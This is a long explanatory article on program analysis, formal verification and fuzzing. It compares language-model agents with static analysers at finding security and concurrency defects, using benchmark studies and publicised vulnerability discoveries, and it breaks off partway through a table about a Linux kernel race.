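# Language models, formal program analysis and the oversight of code written by AI

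## What do program analysis, formal verification and program synthesis do?

Program analysis is the use of software to examine other software, usually to find defects. For decades, program analysis tools relied on explicit rules and mathematical theory. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text and code, now find defects that those tools missed. They also write a growing share of new code, which raises the question of who or what should check it.

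A static analyser uses fixed rules to examine code without running it. Formal verification aims for the stronger result of a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Program synthesis produces a program from a specification, some examples or a description.

### Why every checker has to approximate

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial yes-or-no question about their behaviour. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem covers whether a program ever divides by zero, but not whether it contains an if-statement, because that is a question about the program's text.

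To illustrate the proof, suppose a tool could always tell whether a variable x keeps the value 17 throughout a run. For any program P, we could write a new program that sets x to 17, runs P, and then sets x to 18. In the new program, x keeps the value 17 exactly when P never finishes. The tool could therefore determine whether an arbitrary program halts, but Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do that.

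So a checker has to give something up. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* describes the choice in terms of sets of executions. Testing covers a subset of a program's possible executions and may miss an error in the rest. An analysis can instead cover a superset, which includes every possible execution and some impossible ones, but it may then raise false alarms about the impossible ones. Two other ways around Rice's theorem are to check only systems with a finite number of states, or to have a person supply the hard parts of the argument.

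An analysis is sound if it misses no defect of the kind it covers, given its stated assumptions. (Some testing researchers instead call a tool sound if every defect it reports is real.) On a given body of code, a tool's precision is the share of its reports that are real defects, and its recall is the share of the real defects that it reports.

If 10 of 1,000 functions are defective, a wide tool might flag 200 functions, including all 10 defective ones. Its recall is then 100% and its precision is 5%, with 190 false positives. A narrow tool might flag 10 functions, of which 7 are defective, so its precision and recall are both 70%, and the 3 defects it misses are false negatives. If a person needs half an hour to judge each report, checking the wide tool's reports takes 100 hours and checking the narrow tool's takes 5.

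For oversight, the unflagged functions matter as much as the flagged ones. If the wide tool is sound, nobody needs to search the 800 functions it leaves unflagged for that kind of defect. The narrow tool leaves 990 functions unflagged, and 3 of them are defective, but its output doesn't show which. A good score is not evidence of soundness, because soundness has to hold for every program and can only be established by a proof about the tool. Soundness alone is also easy to achieve. A tool that flags all 1,000 functions is sound, but its precision is 1%, and developers soon stop reading the output of analysers with precision anywhere near that low.

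### Following data and ranges of values

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) defines taint analysis as tracking how attacker-controlled data spreads through a program. An analyst first lists the sources of untrusted data, such as a field in a web form, and the sinks where that data could do harm, such as a database command. The analyser marks every value that comes from a source. When the program copies a marked value or joins it to other text, the result is marked too. The analyser removes the mark when a function makes the data safe, and reports any marked value that reaches a sink.

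If the analyser follows every possible flow, an empty report means that no data from a listed source reaches a listed sink without passing through a cleaning function. The guarantee does not cover sources the analyst forgot to list or cleaning functions that do not work.

Abstract interpretation, the theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977, replaces exact values with a simpler description that is certain to include them. One such description is an interval, a lowest and a highest possible value. Intervals have their own arithmetic: if a lies in [1, 10] and b lies in [−5, 7], then a + b lies in [−4, 17]. The analyser carries intervals through the program line by line. Consider these two lines:

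```
if (refund) { x = -1; } else { x = 1; }
y = 100 / x;
```

The interval for x is [−1, −1] on the path where `refund` is true and [1, 1] on the path where it is false. When the paths meet, the analyser merges these into the smallest single interval that contains both, [−1, 1]. That interval includes 0, so the analyser warns of a division by zero that no run of the program can produce. An analyser that kept the paths separate would avoid this false alarm, but the number of paths to analyse doubles with each independent yes-or-no condition, so 20 conditions give more than a million paths.

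Loops need an extra step. For a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 until it reaches 100, the analyser would compute [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and so on, and it would never stop if the loop had no fixed limit. It therefore jumps ahead to [0, ∞], which is called widening, and then uses the loop's condition to bring the upper bound back to 100.

The result is an invariant, a condition that holds whenever the program reaches that point. If the intervals exclude an error, that error cannot occur on any input. Cousot points out that any automatic method of this kind will raise false alarms on infinitely many correct programs. A finer description removes some of those alarms but takes more computing.

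### Two withdrawals from one account

The programs in the examples so far run one step at a time. Many programs run several threads. Threads are sequences of steps that share memory, and their relative timing changes from run to run. Suppose an account holds 100 and two threads each withdraw 30. A withdrawal reads the balance, subtracts 30 and writes the result back.

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Stored balance |
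|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | writes 70 | | 70 |
| 4 | | writes 70 | 70 |

The bank has paid out 60, but the account shows 70 instead of 40. This is a concurrency defect, an error that appears only under some orderings of the threads' steps. It is also a data race, which *Eraser* (Savage, Burrows and colleagues, 1997) defines as a case where two threads access the same variable, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing prevents the accesses from happening at the same moment.

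The usual remedy is a lock, an object that only one thread can hold at a time. If both threads take the same lock before reading the balance and hold it until they have written the new one, the withdrawals cannot overlap. But if the programmer mistakenly has thread A take lock L1 and thread B take lock L2, both threads can hold their locks at the same time, and the balance can still end at 70.

Eraser, a tool that Savage and colleagues built, catches this by lockset analysis. While the program runs, it tracks, for each shared variable, which locks have been held during every access so far. For the balance, the set starts as {L1, L2}. Thread A accesses the balance while holding L1, and the set shrinks to {L1}. Thread B then accesses it while holding L2, and the set becomes empty. No single lock protected every access, so Eraser issues a warning, even if thread A happened to finish before thread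 B began and the balance came out correctly at 40. Earlier detectors looked for accesses that the synchronisation in one particular run had left unordered, so they could miss a race when the timing was lucky.

This simplest version of the method is too strict, because programs often set up a variable without a lock before any other thread can reach it, which is harmless. Eraser therefore starts to narrow the set only when a second thread accesses the variable. In the bank example, one full withdrawal by A followed by one full withdrawal by B would then produce no warning, and Eraser would warn only at A's next access. Savage and colleagues say that a tool of this kind cannot guarantee freedom from races, because it checks only the code that a test runs.

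A lockset check can also pass a program that loses money. If both threads use the same lock, but each releases it after reading the balance and takes it again before writing, then one lock protects every access and there is no data race. Both reads can still happen before either write, which again leaves the balance at 70. Programmers call this an atomicity violation, because another thread runs between steps that should execute as a unit.

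Such defects are common. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 bugs from four and a half years of work on the core of the Linux operating system. Excluding deadlocks, in which threads wait for a lock that will never come free, 90.7% were atomicity violations or order violations, where steps run in a sequence the programmer did not intend. Some of these are presumably also data races, so the figure does not measure what a lockset check would miss. Of the 200 bugs, 98.5% needed no more than two threads to appear, so the small bank example is more realistic than it looks. The researchers could trace how 85 of the bugs were discovered, and people had found 65.9% of those without an automated tool.

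### Running the program on many inputs

Fuzzing began after a stormy night when noise on a researcher's telephone connection added stray characters that kept crashing ordinary programs. That researcher and two colleagues then wrote a generator of random characters and fed its output to 88 utilities on seven versions of the Unix operating system. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) reports that roughly a quarter to a third of the utilities they tried on each system crashed or hung.

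Many fuzzers now record which parts of the code an input reaches, keep the inputs that reach something new and vary those further. What counts as a fault has changed less. Miller and colleagues counted only crashes and hangs and did not check whether the output was right. A fuzzer that ran the bank program would not report 70 as a fault, because it is a valid number, unless somebody had added a check that the books balance. When a fuzzer does report a crash, the crash happened and the input that caused it is on record, though a crash that depends on thread timing may not recur. Even weeks of fuzzing without a crash do not guarantee that untried inputs won't cause one.

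Random inputs also rarely satisfy narrow conditions. If a program reaches a defect only when its input equals one particular 32-bit number, a random guess will trigger it about once in four billion attempts. Symbolic execution can calculate such an input. It runs the program on symbols that stand for any value, follows both sides of each branch, and records the condition that leads to each side. Suppose a program takes an input x and, when x is greater than 10, computes 100 / (x − 20). On that branch, the tool records x > 10. At the division, it uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to check whether x > 10 and x − 20 = 0 can both hold. The solver returns x = 20, and a person can confirm the failure by running the program normally on 20.

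In *KLEE* (2008), Cadar, Dunbar and Engler applied such a tool to 452 programs and found 56 serious bugs. Like language models more recently, the tool found bugs that earlier methods had missed. Three had been present for more than 15 years in a set of Unix utilities that the researchers considered perhaps the most heavily tested open-source programs in existence.

Symbolic execution is limited by the number of paths through a program, since thirty independent branches in a row produce over a billion. With a memory limit of one gigabyte, KLEE's peak number of partly explored states averaged more than 51,000 per utility. If the tool could finish every path, finding no errors would prove that there were none for inputs up to the chosen size. On real programs it usually stops early and produces a set of very good tests instead of a proof. Tests that report errors also need to be rerun on the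 real program, because Cadar and colleagues saw some false positives caused by errors in KLEE itself or in its model of the operating system.

### Covering every case

Model checking searches exhaustively, but over a smaller model of the system. The user describes the system as a finite set of states with steps between them and writes the specification in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The checker then examines every reachable state and, if the specification fails, returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, call these traces invaluable for debugging and note that some people use the method only for this purpose.

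The search is small enough to do by hand for the two unlocked withdrawals. Each thread does a read and then a write, so there are six ways to interleave the four steps. The balance ends at 40 in the two interleavings where one withdrawal finishes before the other starts, and at 70 in the other four. A model checker given the specification that the balance is 40 once both threads have finished would return one of those four. A test might run the program a thousand times without triggering any of them.

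A larger system can have astronomically many orderings instead of six. Ten processes with ten states each can produce ten billion combined states. Researchers call this growth state explosion, and much of their work since the 1980s has gone into limiting it by merging or compressing states. Some tools check only a fixed number of steps from the start of each execution. Cousot does not count this bounded search as proof, because an error may occur later. A complete search that finds no error guarantees that the specification holds in every execution of the model, but not that the model matches the program.

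Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean are not restricted to finite systems. A person, or now a language model, writes an argument that the program meets its specification, and the software checks each step. For the bank, the theorem might be that for every starting balance of at least 60 and every ordering of the two threads, the final balance is the starting balance minus 60. One proof covers all those balances. The drawback is that proofs take a lot of work to write. Clarke and colleagues recall that in the early days of hand-made proofs, a short program might need a long proof.

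Designers have two main ways to make a proof checker trustworthy, and both keep the critical part small. Edinburgh LCF, a system from the 1970s, enclosed the rules of logic in a kernel. The rest of the software could obtain a theorem only by having the kernel apply those rules to axioms or existing theorems (Paulson 2025, *50 years of proof assistants*). The other way is to write out the whole proof in elementary steps, however long it gets, so that a small independent program can check it again. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, traces the requirement that proofs be checkable in this way to the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) covers only proof assistants that meet it.

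Neither design removes the need for trust. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* notes that a faulty kernel or contradictory axioms would let false theorems through. Engineers try to keep the trusted part short enough for people to inspect. The trusted base, everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean, also includes the model of the machine and the specification. If the bank's specification required only that the balance never fall below zero, the run that ends at 70 would satisfy it, even though the customer received 30 for free.

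### Producing code and reviewing it

Program synthesis, which has a long history in formal methods, means producing a program automatically from a formal specification, a handful of examples or a description in ordinary language. Examples can leave the intended program unclear. If a function must turn 3 into 9 and 5 into 25, it could square the number, or multiply it by 8 and subtract 15. A third example, 2 into 4, rules out the second formula, but no finite list of examples rules out every wrong program. A complete formal specification does, and a synthesiser that works from one can check its result against it. A language model that writes code from a paragraph of English is also performing synthesis, but it has no formal specification to check the code against. Someone then has to judge the result by testing it, reading it or writing the missing specification afterwards.

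An AI reviewer is a language model that reads code and reports defects without proving that none remain. The capable ones are agents, which work in a loop and can search the code, compile it, run it or start other tools. Bajaj and colleagues describe the usual order of work. The agent first learns how the target fits together, then chooses which parts and kinds of defect to focus on. It forms a hypothesis about a specific defect and tests it, often by writing an input or a small program that should trigger the defect. If the test fails, the agent drops the hypothesis or gathers more evidence and tries again. It then reports the hypotheses that survive.

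With the bank program, an agent might read the withdrawal code, look up its callers, find that one takes L1 and the other L2, and suspect a lost withdrawal. It could then write a test that pauses one thread between its read and its write, run it, and get 70 instead of 40. The agent forms its suspicion by reading the code, without a fixed rule for what to look for, but the test result is as good as a fuzzer's evidence because it comes from running the program. Bajaj and colleagues also allow a second agent to verify the suspicion, which is weaker because two models can misread the same code in the same way.

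One of their own cases shows the loop on real code. The Linux kernel can make several network connections act as one, and in one mode a thread sends each packet over all of them, using a copy for every connection except the last, which gets the original. If another thread adds a connection at the wrong moment, the sending thread can treat two connections in turn as the last and use memory that it has already released. This defect lasted from January 2022 to March 2026, although fuzzers ran on the code continuously and several rounds of review had covered it. The agent identified the sending and configuration functions that could interfere with each other and ran a fuzzer on them. When the fuzzer produced a crash, the agent read the crash report, proposed the race as the cause and wrote a program to confirm it. It succeeded within several hours, after many failed attempts.

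The find came from both the fuzzer and the model. Bajaj and colleagues count around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel from work of this kind, and more than 20 bugs have official vulnerability numbers so far. That is a lot for heavily tested code, but these counts don't give precision or recall. Precision would require the number of hypotheses that agents reported and that turned out wrong, and recall would require the number of defects still in the kernel, which nobody knows.

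## Do language models find more security defects than static analysers?

Researchers can compare language models with static analysers by measuring precision and recall on code whose defects they already know, whereas crash counts from the Linux kernel cannot settle the question. In two such studies, from 2025 and 2026, language models found more of the known defects than static analysers did. In the larger study, the best agent found 192 of 265 defects and the best analyser found 37. It is harder to say how much of that gap would remain on new code.

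### Ten small projects

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) compared three static analysers with three language models on ten small C# projects. The projects contained 63 known vulnerabilities, such as database commands open to injected text, passwords written into the code and weak encryption. The analysers ran with default settings. Each model received a whole project in one prompt, with a list of the kinds of vulnerability to look for.

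| Tool | Defects found (of 63) | Reports | Average recall | Average precision | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 13 | 15 | 0.187 | 0.567 | 0.260 |
| CodeQL | 21 | 26 | 0.284 | 0.625 | 0.386 |
| Snyk Code | 42 | 57 | 0.523 | 0.686 | 0.546 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 74 | 0.877 | 0.757 | 0.797 |
| Mistral Large | 48 | 61 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.753 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52 | 70 | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.750 |

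F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either precision or recall is low.

The models had clearly higher recall, but their lead in average precision comes from how Gnieciak and Szandala calculated the average. They calculated precision separately for each project and gave a tool zero wherever it reported nothing, which SonarQube did in four of the ten projects. If we pool all the reports instead, 13 of SonarQube's 15 reports were correct (87%), compared with 21 of CodeQL's 26 (81%) and 55 of GPT-4.1's 74 (74%). SonarQube and CodeQL missed far more defects than the models, but their reports were slightly more likely to be correct. Snyk Code, which uses machine learning as well as rules, had about the same pooled precision as GPT-4.1 and found two thirds of the defects.

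The models always named the right file for the defects they found but always gave the wrong position in it. Gnieciak and Szandala counted these reports as correct. That is reasonable for projects of 3,145 to 5,317 characters, where a developer can find the defect without a line number. Finding it would take much longer in a file of many thousands of lines.

All three models are now several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The task was also much easier than a real review, because each project would fit on two or three printed pages.

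### 265 defects in full-sized projects

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, collected 265 publicly known vulnerabilities of eight types from real projects, including the Linux kernel. The types included memory leaks, uses of memory that the program had already released, and path traversal, where a request reaches a file outside the folder it should be limited to. The researchers tested four analysers and two general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The agents could search the code and run commands but could not search the internet.

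| Tool | Found in C and C++ (of 110) | Found in Java (of 155) | Warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 65 | 127 | 626 | 31% |
| Codex | 66 | 99 | 355 | 46% |
| CodeQL | 15 | 22 | 1,352 | 3% |
| SpotBugs | not applicable | 23 | 950 | 2% |
| Semgrep | 0 | 7 (of 105) | 2,174 | 0.3% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 | not applicable | 23 | 0% |

The precision figures are probably too low for every tool. Li and colleagues counted a warning as false if it concerned a file with a known vulnerability but did not match that vulnerability, and some of those warnings may point to real defects that nobody has reported. A great many of them would have to be real defects to close the gap between 3% and 31%.

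In the study by Li and colleagues, the advantage over static analysers belonged mainly to agents that explore the code freely. The study also tested five research tools that use a language model for fixed steps in a set procedure. One of them, RepoAudit, found 2 of the 110 defects in C and C++ with GPT-5.4, while Codex, which could choose where to look, found 66 with the same model. RepoAudit asks the model to describe paths through the program in a fixed format, and the descriptions were often incomplete or unreadable to the next step. Another of the five, INFERROI, came close to Codex on Java resource leaks, the one type of defect it was designed for, finding 33 of 50 against Codex's 39.

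The analysers found fewer defects partly because they lacked information about the projects. A memory leak occurs when a program reserves memory and never releases it. Large projects often reserve memory through their own functions, and an analyser that does not recognise those functions cannot detect that the memory needs to be released. In one Linux example, a function reserved memory for a message through the project's own `nlmsg_new` and then returned early without releasing it. CodeQL missed the leak because its standard rules did not cover such functions. The agents also missed it, because their text searches did not pick out `nlmsg_new` in a file of more than 17,000 lines.

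Li and colleagues then gave the tools a correct list of the functions that reserve and release memory in each project, and repeated the test on 50 leaks. CodeQL's count rose from 3 to 28, Codex's from 34 to 45, and Claude Code's from 40 to 48. CodeQL's method could therefore find more than half of the leaks, and had missed most of those because it lacked the function names. Even with the list, CodeQL found fewer leaks than either agent had found without it. Many of the leaks that CodeQL still missed involved memory that the program had stored in a larger data structure, which CodeQL's rules assume other code will release.

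### The same tools on current code

The 265 defects were all known in advance. Li and colleagues also ran the tools on recent versions of 24 projects and modules, where the number of defects is unknown, and estimated what share of the warnings were wrong. Codex raised 44 warnings, of which 9 were wrong. Claude Code raised 131, of which 103 were wrong. CodeQL raised 6,874, and 704 of the 829 that the researchers sampled were wrong.

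By the same count, 125 of the sampled CodeQL warnings on current code were right, compared with 35 from Codex and 28 from Claude Code, even though CodeQL had done far worse than the agents on the known defects. The higher count doesn't make CodeQL the better tool. Of the 125 correct warnings, 72 came from a single multimedia project, GPAC, and many of those may have the same underlying cause. GPAC also accounts for 6,345 of CodeQL's warnings, most of them for functions that CodeQL reports as possibly returning a null pointer, though under the project's own conventions they never do. At half an hour per warning, reviewing all 6,345 would take more than 3,000 hours.

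These figures also rely on Codex to judge whether each warning was right, including its own. Li and colleagues checked 621 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 94%. That is good accuracy overall, but it does not rule out a bias towards Codex's own warnings. There were only 44 of these, so a few misjudgements would change the error rate noticeably.

### Old defects in widely used code

Most of the publicity has gone to individual discoveries in software that people had used and tested for decades. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, had Claude Code search the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities one file at a time. One defect it found was in NFS, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* traces the defect to a change from 2003, when a developer added a 112-byte buffer for storing replies. The developer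 noted that this was enough for the largest reply stored at the time, and that lock requests would come later. A reply that refuses a lock can include an owner name of up to 1,024 bytes and reach 1,056 bytes in total, so the server can write past the end of the buffer.

Carlini used the model Opus 4.6. Models he tried that were a few months older found only a small fraction of the same bugs. The article names no analyser or fuzzer that anybody had previously run on the NFS code, and it gives no false positive rate. Carlini had fixed or reported only five vulnerabilities, and he had not had time to check several hundred more crashes.

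According to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), most server firmware, the software that runs first when a server starts, is built on open-source code called EDK II. EDK II copies certain network error messages into a 504-byte field, and mistakes in the copying loop, dating from April 2008, let an oversized message run past the end. The Hacker News, in *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), reports that a Google team found the defect in May with a review system built on its Gemini models. An unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September, working from the code alone.

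The defect had survived a fair amount of scrutiny. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, relays Anthropic's account that maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. Researchers at the security company Quarkslab had also studied the package, and in January 2024 they published nine other flaws in its code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. That code had contained a copy of the faulty calculation since 2010. However, The Hacker News notes that the package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. Faisal's article does not mention static analysers or say which parts of the package the fuzzers reached.

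Two more cases come from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic initially restricted to about 50 organisations. One is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that automated testing tools had hit it five million times without catching it. This is unusually specific evidence about fuzzing, because it means the tests reached the relevant code without triggering the fault. It is not evidence about static analysers, which do not run the code. The other is a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. VentureBeat writes that static analysers, fuzzers and human auditors had all missed it, and that finding it required reasoning about how several network options interact.

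### Did the analysers miss these defects?

Each of these discoveries shows that a defect survived, but an analyser might still have been able to flag it. Perhaps nobody had run one on that code, or the analyser's rules did not include the project's own functions. An analyser may also have flagged the right line in a list of warnings that nobody finished reading.

The last possibility is quite plausible for the NFS overflow, because data of variable length arrives from outside and ends up in a fixed-size buffer, and taint analysis follows that kind of flow. Such a warning could be buried among many others. CodeQL found 12 of the 35 known null-pointer defects in the C and C++ projects that Li and colleagues studied, but it raised 1,110 warnings, more than 90 for each defect it found. In the same study, Semgrep raised 2,075 warnings and found 6 path traversal defects.

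Someone could check this by running the common analysers, with their usual rules, on the kernel as it was before the fix, and seeing whether they report the overflow and how many warnings come before it. If they do report it, the model's contribution was to pick out that warning as worth attention and confirm it. That would still be very useful to the maintainers, but it would be different from detecting a defect that the analysers could not.

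Old defects are also a biased sample. Suppose a program starts with 100 defects, and its developers run an analyser that finds 60 of them, which they fix before release. Users and researchers later discover the other 40, which end up in benchmarks. The analyser scores zero on those 40. A language model that finds 60% of defects of every kind will score about 60% on them, although the two tools would have tied on the original 100. I expect some of this effect in any benchmark of publicly known vulnerabilities, including that of Li and colleagues, since many large projects already run analysers. Its size is unknown because projects rarely record what an analyser caught before release.

 

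### Budgets, memorisation and selective reporting

The discoveries also took more effort than an ordinary analyser run. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic adds that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which run will succeed. Extra runs would not help an analyser, which normally gives the same warnings each time it applies the same rules to the same code. A fairer comparison would be to spend $20,000 on an expert who writes analyser rules for OpenBSD and reads the warnings, but neither benchmark includes anything like that.

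Higher spending does not explain why the agents found more defects in the study by Li and colleagues. On the 24 current projects, Codex cost an average of $5.38 per project and took 15 minutes, Claude Code cost $9.67 and took 13 minutes, and CodeQL took 21 minutes. Some of the specialised research tools found less than the agents but cost much more. One RepoAudit run cost $1,247.66.

Memorisation is a more serious worry for the benchmarks. The 265 vulnerabilities were public, so the models may have seen descriptions or fixes of them in training. Li and colleagues read the agents' sessions and found no sign that they relied on them, but a model can benefit from something it has seen without mentioning it. The discoveries in the field are stronger evidence on this point. Google's system found the EDK II defect months before the project published its advisory on 22 October 2026, and Anthropic's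 model found it weeks before.

Those discoveries have the opposite weakness, because they come without a count of failures. Anthropic (2026) lists 5,087 vulnerabilities it had disclosed to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026, and it knew of patches for 629 of them. The other 4,458 are not necessarily false positives, since maintainers may not have got to them. But the figures leave out the reports that Anthropic's staff rejected before disclosure, so they can't be used to calculate the models' precision. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* describes the material that accompanied the Mythos announcement as a "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". Anthropic and Google also sell the models and choose which discoveries to publicise. One reason to give the two benchmarks more weight is that they come from university researchers.

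### Where static analysers still do well

On the 265 known defects, both agents matched or beat every analyser in all eight categories. The analysers' remaining strengths are therefore narrower than a whole category of defect.

Static analysers do best where somebody can state the pattern and name the functions involved. Memory leaks are the clearest example: CodeQL's count rose from 3 to 28 once it had the right function names. Path traversal also suits static analysers fairly well, because the untrusted input and the file operation are often standard functions. Of the 49 path traversal cases, CodeQL and SpotBugs each found 16, Codex found 37 and Claude Code found 44. CodeQL found up to three that no other tool did.

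Analysers are also better suited to listing every instance of a simple pattern. On GPAC, Codex reported 4 possible null-pointer defects and Claude Code reported 15, while about a quarter of CodeQL's sampled warnings were correct. A team that has decided to check every such pointer would want CodeQL's longer list, even with its false alarms. The defects that the agents missed also tended to be in longer files, where a text search can miss code that an analyser would process.

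A fixed rule also works well for detecting outdated libraries, because the answer depends on a list of versions that changes constantly. Gnieciak and Szandala found that GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large warned that libraries were outdated when they were the latest versions. An analyser with a current list would avoid this mistake, and an agent that can look up versions could avoid it too.

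## Do language models find more concurrency defects?

Language models have also found more concurrency defects than a static analyser, at least in the closest direct comparison so far. In a set of Windows services with 64 vulnerable functions, the best agent found all 64 and the analyser found at most 35. Results from other tests are more mixed. An agent asked to reproduce known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel succeeded less than half as often on races as on other defects, and several weaker models miss most races in programs of more than 100 lines.

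### Why races are hard for every method

Suppose two threads run n steps each. An interleaving amounts to a choice of which n of the 2n places in the sequence go to the first thread, so the number of interleavings is

(2n)! / (n!)²

The two bank withdrawals had two steps each, so their steps can be interleaved in 4! / (2!)² = 6 ways. With ten steps each there are 184,756 ways, and with twenty there are about 138 billion. Adding one step to each thread multiplies the number by nearly four.

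Many of these orderings lead to the same result, because only steps that touch shared memory can affect the other thread. But the orderings that cause a failure may be rare. Suppose a defect appears only if one thread acts within a particular microsecond, and that thread's timing varies at random over ten milliseconds. Then one run in 10,000 will trigger the defect, and a test that repeats the run 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of missing it.

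A test also needs the right input. *Breaking the Coupling* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides the search into inputs, which determine whether two threads touch the same memory, and schedules, which determine whether they do so at the same time. If a test of the bank program makes only one withdrawal, the program will not lose money under any schedule.

Hardware is a further obstacle to finding concurrency bugs in the Linux kernel. Of the 200 bugs that Gong and colleagues studied, 27.5% appear only after a specific interrupt, a signal that makes the processor break off its current work. Syzbot, the kernel's main continuous testing service, cannot trigger 45% of the 200 because they depend on hardware or settings that its virtual machines lack. Concurrency bugs stayed in the kernel for 1,258 days on average, compared with 765 days for typical kernel bugs.

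A sound static analyser does not depend on thread timing to find a race, but *Beyond Locks and Thread IDs* (2026) describes reducing false positives as crucial for usability. To rule out a race, the analyser has to recognise what prevents two accesses from happening at the same time, such as a lock or the fact that one thread starts only after another has finished with the data. The paper extends sound race detection to several kinds of synchronisation that earlier detectors mostly did not handle.

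### Twenty Windows objects

*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) compared agents with a static analyser on Windows services, using machine code because Microsoft does not publish the source. These services use the Component Object Model (COM), a standard that lets one program call functions of an object in another program. Some objects handle one call at a time, while others let calls run simultaneously and must protect any shared data in their own code.

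One function in a printing service has the typical defect, with the same pattern as the bank example. It reads the address of an old block of memory, releases that block, reserves a new one and stores the new address, all without a lock. If two threads both read the old address before either replaces it, they release the same block twice.

The analyser, COMRace, combines taint analysis with lockset analysis. It tracks which functions access each field of an object and which locks they hold, and flags all the functions that use a field if their locks are inconsistent. COMRace was hard to obtain, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it with some improvements and checked that their version, COMRace++, matched the original's reported results. They also built an agent, SLYP, which gives a model tools for turning machine code into a more readable form and tracing calls between functions. Codex and Claude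 Code had a more basic set of these tools.

| Tool | Vulnerable functions found (of 64) | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP with GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 97% |
| SLYP with Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 61 | 5 | 92% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 49 | 17 | 74% |
| SLYP with Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 7 | 86% |
| COMRace++, setting with most finds | 35 | 216 | 14% |
| COMRace++, setting with fewest false positives | 30 | 147 | 17% |

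Even Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, found more defects than the analyser did. If each report takes half an hour to check, a person would need 108 hours to dismiss the analyser's 216 false positives and one hour to dismiss SLYP's two.

The list of 64 defects came partly from the agents themselves. SLYP, Codex and Claude Code all examined the 20 objects, which have 379 functions that a client can call. The researchers checked every candidate by hand, writing a program that made the service crash, and Microsoft confirmed the results. The researchers also added defects that other people had reported independently. COMRace++ could not contribute to the list, so any real defect that it alone detected would count as a false positive. SLYP's perfect score therefore means that it found every defect that the three agents and the outside reporters had found, but the services may contain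 others that all of them missed.

Some of the 216 false positives may also be real data races. The benchmark counts a race only if it corrupts memory, whereas lockset analysis flags any inconsistently protected access. Lee and colleagues explain that the analyser cannot distinguish a dangerous operation from a harmless copy. A security team would still have to read those reports, but COMRace++ was partly searching for a broader class of races than the agents were.

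Even with these allowances, COMRace++ did badly. If each false positive is a separate function, as the scoring suggests, its widest setting flagged 251 of the 379 functions. Choosing 251 functions at random would include about 42 of the 64 vulnerable ones, more than the 35 that COMRace++ found.

COMRace++ missed races for reasons that have little to do with threads or locks. It lost track of data where the compiled code adjusted an object's address in an unusual way, could not work out the targets of some indirect calls, and recovered some helper functions only in part. In every setting, it found nothing in at least five of the 20 objects. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that models read compiled Windows code better than this analyser does. It is weaker evidence that models are better at finding races in general, because an analyser with the source code would have the type information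 and could identify more of the call targets.

The agents' scores are also somewhat generous, because Lee and colleagues ran each agent three times on each object and counted only its best run. Someone examining new code would not know which run was best, so they would have to combine all three and accept the extra false positives. The analyser had a similar but smaller advantage, since its result of 35 is the best from five settings.

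All three agents received the same prompts, which instructed them to look for races that corrupt memory. SLYP's design also requires a description of the target's synchronisation functions, object lifetime rules and valid call orders. An expert has to supply this knowledge for both an agent and COMRace, but can write it as text for the agent instead of programming it into an analyser. Lee and colleagues adapted SLYP to Windows kernel drivers largely by changing the prompt, and it found eight more defects of three kinds there.

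SLYP's tools helped the general agents: Codex found all 64 functions with them and Claude Code found 62. Without its extra tools, SLYP found 62 with GPT-5.4 and 59 with Opus 4.6. Memorisation probably explains little of these results, because Microsoft patched the 24 newly discovered vulnerabilities after the models' training data ended.

### A race that gave fuzzers no signal

The comparison with COMRace says nothing about fuzzers, which are the main automatic defence against races in the Linux kernel. The clearest case there is the defect in combined network connections that Bajaj and colleagues found, now numbered CVE-2026-31419. Suppose the group starts with connections A and B, and only the last connection should get the original packet instead of a copy:

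| Step | Sending thread | Configuration thread | Last connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is not last, so it gets a copy | | B |
| 2 | B is last, so it gets the original, which the kernel then releases | | B |
| 3 | | adds C | C |
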